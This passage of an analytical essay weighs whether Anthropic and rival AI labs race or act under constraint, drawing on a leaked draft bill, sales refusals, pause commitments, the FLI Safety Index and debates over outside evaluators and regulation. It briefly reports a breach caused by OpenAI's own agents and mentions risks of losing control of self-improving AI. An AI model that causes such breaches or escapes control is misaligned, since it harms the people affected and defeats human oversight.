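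Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the company had shared the draft bill with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its proposals in legal form. The bill would have let the Commerce Department, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards. It would also have overridden some state laws, and Cimino promised to make clearer which powers the states would keep. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone, so a government must be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. Mowshowitz thought the draft put Anthropic's business interests first. That may be right, but Anthropic also had a respectable reason to want a court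 involved, because in June it had to take two models offline under a government order that did not explain the security concern in detail.

Mowshowitz summarises Amodei's own list as Anthropic's support for SB 53, its strict filters against biological weapons, the delay of Mythos, an essay on AI policy, the clash with the Pentagon, support for chip export controls, the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, detailed safety reports, and a recent contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei said that supporting SB 53 was politically dangerous when AI regulation was unpopular, and that competitors sometimes win customers by pointing out how much legitimate biology Anthropic's filters block.

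Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies shows how hard it is to isolate a motive. Since September 2025 it has turned away firms with majority owners in China, even if the firms operate elsewhere. In his February statement on the Pentagon dispute, Amodei said the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue. A loss of $300 million would be about 3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. The ban is a sacrifice, since those customers could buy from a competitor. But it also makes it harder for Chinese developers to train their models on Claude's answers, which protects Anthropic's lead.

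The ban fits Amodei's view that China is the dangerous competitor. It does not express a general objection to dealing with authoritarian governments, since Anthropic accepted Qatari state money in the same month and Amodei had told staff that selling Claude in the Gulf was entirely positive. The ban shows that Anthropic will give up revenue for something its leaders believe, but it is weak evidence about whether the company would give up its competitive position.

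### Can two lists settle it?

Amodei claims that his nine items far outweigh Calvin's. Counting them won't test that claim, and neither man chose a representative sample. Each of the three mistakes Amodei conceded made Anthropic's models look safer, justified its lead or weakened outside control of the company. One might expect some innocent slips to go against the company's interests, but Calvin was looking for decisions that favoured it, so his list would look like this even if Anthropic had made just as many mistakes that hurt it.

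An item is useful evidence only if it is more likely under one account of Anthropic than under the other. Suppose a reader starts with even odds between the racing charge and the constrained-actor account. Either kind of lab would buy computers and use its own models for research, so Calvin's first four items don't change the odds. Suppose next that a constrained actor had a 40% chance of refusing the Pentagon's terms under threat and a racer had a 10% chance. The refusal moves the odds to 4 to 1 in favour of the constrained-actor account. If a racer had an 80% chance of dropping the pause commitment before it had to and a constrained actor had a 40% chance, dropping it lowers the odds to 2 to 1.

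These figures are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. A cynic who thinks the refusal was good marketing might say there is a 50% chance that a racer would also have refused. With that one change, the same two decisions give odds of 5 to 2 in favour of the racing charge. So Calvin's supporters and Amodei's disagree mostly about what a company that cared only about winning would have done, and neither list addresses that.

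Amodei also argues more broadly that much of what Calvin criticises follows from Anthropic's long-held strategy of staying at the frontier and pulling rivals upwards. If so, the chip team and the computing deals should be judged together, by whether this "race to the top" is justified. Mowshowitz cautions that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make its sacrifices in several cases, some of them not obvious to the public. If he is right, Anthropic deserves less credit for those sacrifices.

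### Evidence that separates the two readings

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders published the MisAnthropic Statement. It accuses Anthropic of trying to be first with self-improving AI while warning that people might lose control of such AI or that it might leave too much power in a few hands. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that signed the statement, headlined its announcement *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The statement's description is fair, but a lab constrained by determined rivals would race too. To judge whether competition forced a lab's conduct, one has to look at decisions in which it left the lab some choice.

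One such piece of evidence is the size of a concession compared with the need for it. A lab that concedes only out of necessity should stop when the need ends. Anthropic kept selling shares to Gulf funds when it had far more cash than it was spending, and OpenAI tried to end its non-profit's control of the business although investors turned out to want only the profit cap removed. Caution could also lead a lab to take more than it turns out to need, but that explains one or two such cases better than a series of them. On this point, the record favours the charge of racing.

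Anthropic's conduct while in the lead favours the constrained-actor account. It held back Mythos and later postponed a training run when it could have pressed its advantage. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had criticised the labs because their calls for a pause all depended on several companies in several countries stopping together, and no company had committed to move first. Anthropic's postponement that November was a small exception to this pattern.

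*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) explains the same conduct differently. On this account, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It will then stop, use up its lead on alignment research, and then let AI accelerate its own development in the hope of making the world safe with one decisive act. A lab with this plan would race while sincerely intending to be careful, and its current behaviour would reveal little about whether it would really stop. CA23 thinks the plan is deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month when it stops. But CA23 grants that commercial success is very useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

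Refusals that lose a lab money are also useful evidence, but of something narrower than people often assume. They show that a lab will give up revenue, which is different from slowing its research and falling behind competitors. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much it seemed to take for Anthropic to make a decision that risked falling behind. The record partly supports this concern, since Anthropic has turned away Chinese-controlled customers for over a year, while its research delays have lasted weeks. The Pentagon dispute is stronger evidence because the threatened boycott could have deprived Anthropic of its computing suppliers and therefore its place at the frontier.

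Nearly all of this evidence concerns Anthropic. Google has made no comparable public refusal in these cases, and OpenAI's main act of restraint followed a breach by its own agents. The constrained-actor account could be true of only one lab.

### Sincere people and steady incentives

The people running a lab may also mean what they say and still gradually change their positions. Zarkesh, who still believes that Amodei cares immensely about the world, gives the clearest account of how this might happen. If employees think that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises that keep it ahead become easier to justify. Zarkesh describes the company as first doubting whether it should do capabilities research at all, then aiming to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally seeing it as desirable to push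 towards AI that improves itself.

The inequality for judging concessions, *qV* > *c* + *s* + *d*, shows why sincerity offers so little protection. In the earlier example, *V*, the good that the lab does by staying at the frontier, was 2 percentage points, which justified a concession if *c* + *s* + *d* came to less than 0.2 points. If the lab's staff come to believe that *V* is 4, the limit they accept rises to 0.4 points, even though only their opinion of themselves has changed.

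Their opinion of other labs matters just as much, because *V* depends on who would take the lab's place. Zarkesh worries that this gives Anthropic an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, especially Sam Altman and OpenAI. An employee who becomes more charitable towards OpenAI has to become less comfortable with Anthropic's own acceleration, which is painful for people whose identity rests on doing good. Zarkesh says this motivated reasoning was hard to recognise among intelligent colleagues with similar biases, and fully noticed it only after leaving.

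Ben Thompson, who writes about the business of technology, reaches a related conclusion from outside and with less alarm. Thompson asks why Anthropic released Fable if the underlying Mythos model was so dangerous, and why it then fought a government that was doing what Anthropic claimed to want. Thompson argues that labs have lost tens of billions of dollars building models that cheaper open models soon imitate, so they badly need a direct relationship with customers. Any company in that position would want to release its best product. Thompson thinks Anthropic is unusual because its belief in its own commitment to safety lets it do so aggressively, and even challenge the government, with a clear conscience.

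Thompson treats that belief as a source of strength, and the two disputes with the government suggest why. The confidence that lets Anthropic release a powerful model also let it refuse the Pentagon. A company that doubted itself more might have made fewer concessions, but it might also have taken fewer stands.

The next table compares what each account would lead one to expect with what the labs have done.

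| Conduct | Racing charge | Constrained-actor account | Drift | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceding under pressure | Expected | Expected | Expected | Often |
| Conceding more than necessary | Expected | Surprising | Expected | Often |
| Holding back while ahead | Surprising | Expected | Possible | Anthropic, for weeks or months |
| Refusing at serious risk to itself | Surprising | Possible | Possible if the line is clear | Anthropic, once |
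| Restoring an old standard | Surprising | Expected when pressure eases | Surprising | Never fully |

Drift fits the record best. It explains why Anthropic stood firm against an explicit demand with a deadline but let its understanding about rank lapse over several years, without anyone ever having to decide to abandon it. However, drift is also the vaguest of the three explanations, and because it is compatible with almost any refusal, the evidence is less likely to contradict it.

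It is also hard to distinguish from people learning. Anthropic's leaders knew much more about the industry in 2026 than in 2022, and some changes of mind are correct. Anthropic made at least one change deliberately, since Holden Karnofsky spent a year arguing for the end of the pause commitment. Amodei has also moved towards caution. He saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023 but was calling for one by 2026, which is hard to explain if incentives push a lab in only one direction. Zarkesh accepts part of this point and gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for bringing in outside evaluators, delaying the training run and moving researchers to safety work.

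Zarkesh came close to predicting how Anthropic would respond to a proposal for coordination. OpenAI had recently published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, as a possible basis for agreed limits on progress. Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch", because labs guard such figures closely, but feared that Anthropic would struggle to trust a competitor or accept a mechanism that weakened its own position. There would be reasonable arguments against almost any mechanism, and even Anthropic might not be able to separate those arguments from its own interests.

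On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. These objections are reasonable, as Zarkesh said they would be, and the letter calls the measure a very rough guide to harm. The fear about trust looks too pessimistic so far, but a better test will be whether Anthropic accepts some other limit that disadvantages it more than OpenAI.

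### Do safety-focused labs score better?

An outside comparison should show whether safety-focused labs behave just like their competitors. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies from public documents, test results, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, on the American scale from 0 points for an F to 4 for an A. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the areas.

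Meta and xAI make the best comparison with the three safety-focused labs because they are also American and have plenty of money.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
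| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

The other four companies, three Chinese developers and the French company Mistral, scored between 0.33 and 0.88. The three safety-focused labs averaged 2.3, and the other six companies averaged 0.8. A lack of money cannot explain the whole gap, since Meta and xAI could afford to do better.

The three labs each received their lowest grade in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. They give the danger of such AI as a main reason for their care. They still did clearly better than the other six labs, which all failed, but the panel did not consider their performance good. Reviewers found that none of the three had an explicit safety strategy, and one called Anthropic's plan sensible but "entirely inadequate".

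The scores have several limitations. The institute cannot verify what companies say about themselves, so a lab that publishes a lot has an advantage over one that takes equal care in private. Reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, and not all of them graded every area. The index gives credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, so agreeing with the institute can raise a lab's score a little. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, where Calvin works. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before Anthropic's November delay and OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face breach.

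The reviewers' treatment of military work shows the effect of so much discretion. They explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, although Google and OpenAI had given up more of their earlier limits. They criticized Anthropic over a reported link between Claude and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said that he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's limits because a person had made the final decision. Anthropic refused two kinds of military work and accepted many others. Still, it is odd that the reviewers marked down only Anthropic, since no other lab refused any military work.

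According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates don't fully support this, because OpenAI added its clause in April 2025 and Google weakened its language about pausing that September, months before Anthropic dropped its commitment. However, Anthropic's earlier clause of October 2024 could have influenced them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded more broadly that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

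Another way to compare companies is to check them against promises they have all made. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that the White House obtained in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights well could still score zero because it prefers not to disclose how.

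OpenAI's high score also shows that this method can miss concessions. The company had promised to test its models before release, and it did, but sometimes in only a week. A checklist can establish whether a company does what it promised, but the labs' concessions have often changed how well they do it or what they promise next.

### Who should decide?

In all three accounts, the companies judge their own compromises, which David Karpf thinks is the real problem. Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. He thinks commercial interests predictably skew good intentions, so it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation even if its leaders are sincere.

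Karpf's main example is Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and may be reluctant to annoy a future employer. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts Andersen audited.

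METR's record is partial evidence against Karpf's criticism. METR published a detailed criticism of Anthropic's staff survey and disclosed that the company had redacted much of the most informative evidence. An evaluator that depended entirely on Anthropic's goodwill would probably have been less critical. But METR could not publish that evidence or delay a model, which supports Karpf's point that access without legal authority is a weak check.

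Karpf is less fair when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei has asked for binding limits on the pace of progress, including some that would restrict Anthropic early. Karpf's narrower complaint, that Anthropic favours rules that suit it, is harder to dismiss after the leaked draft bill.

Congress has since considered going further than that draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals as of early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues also report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December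 to hire outside safety auditors. That supplies some of the government pressure Karpf wanted, though hiring an outside auditor did not prevent fraud at Enron.

Moving the decision to the government would not always produce more caution. In February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove two limits, and in June the Commerce Department, under the same administration, restricted two of the company's models. A regulator with published standards and decisions that companies can challenge in court would be more predictable than either intervention. It would also apply the same rules to the rivals whose behaviour the labs cite to justify their compromises.
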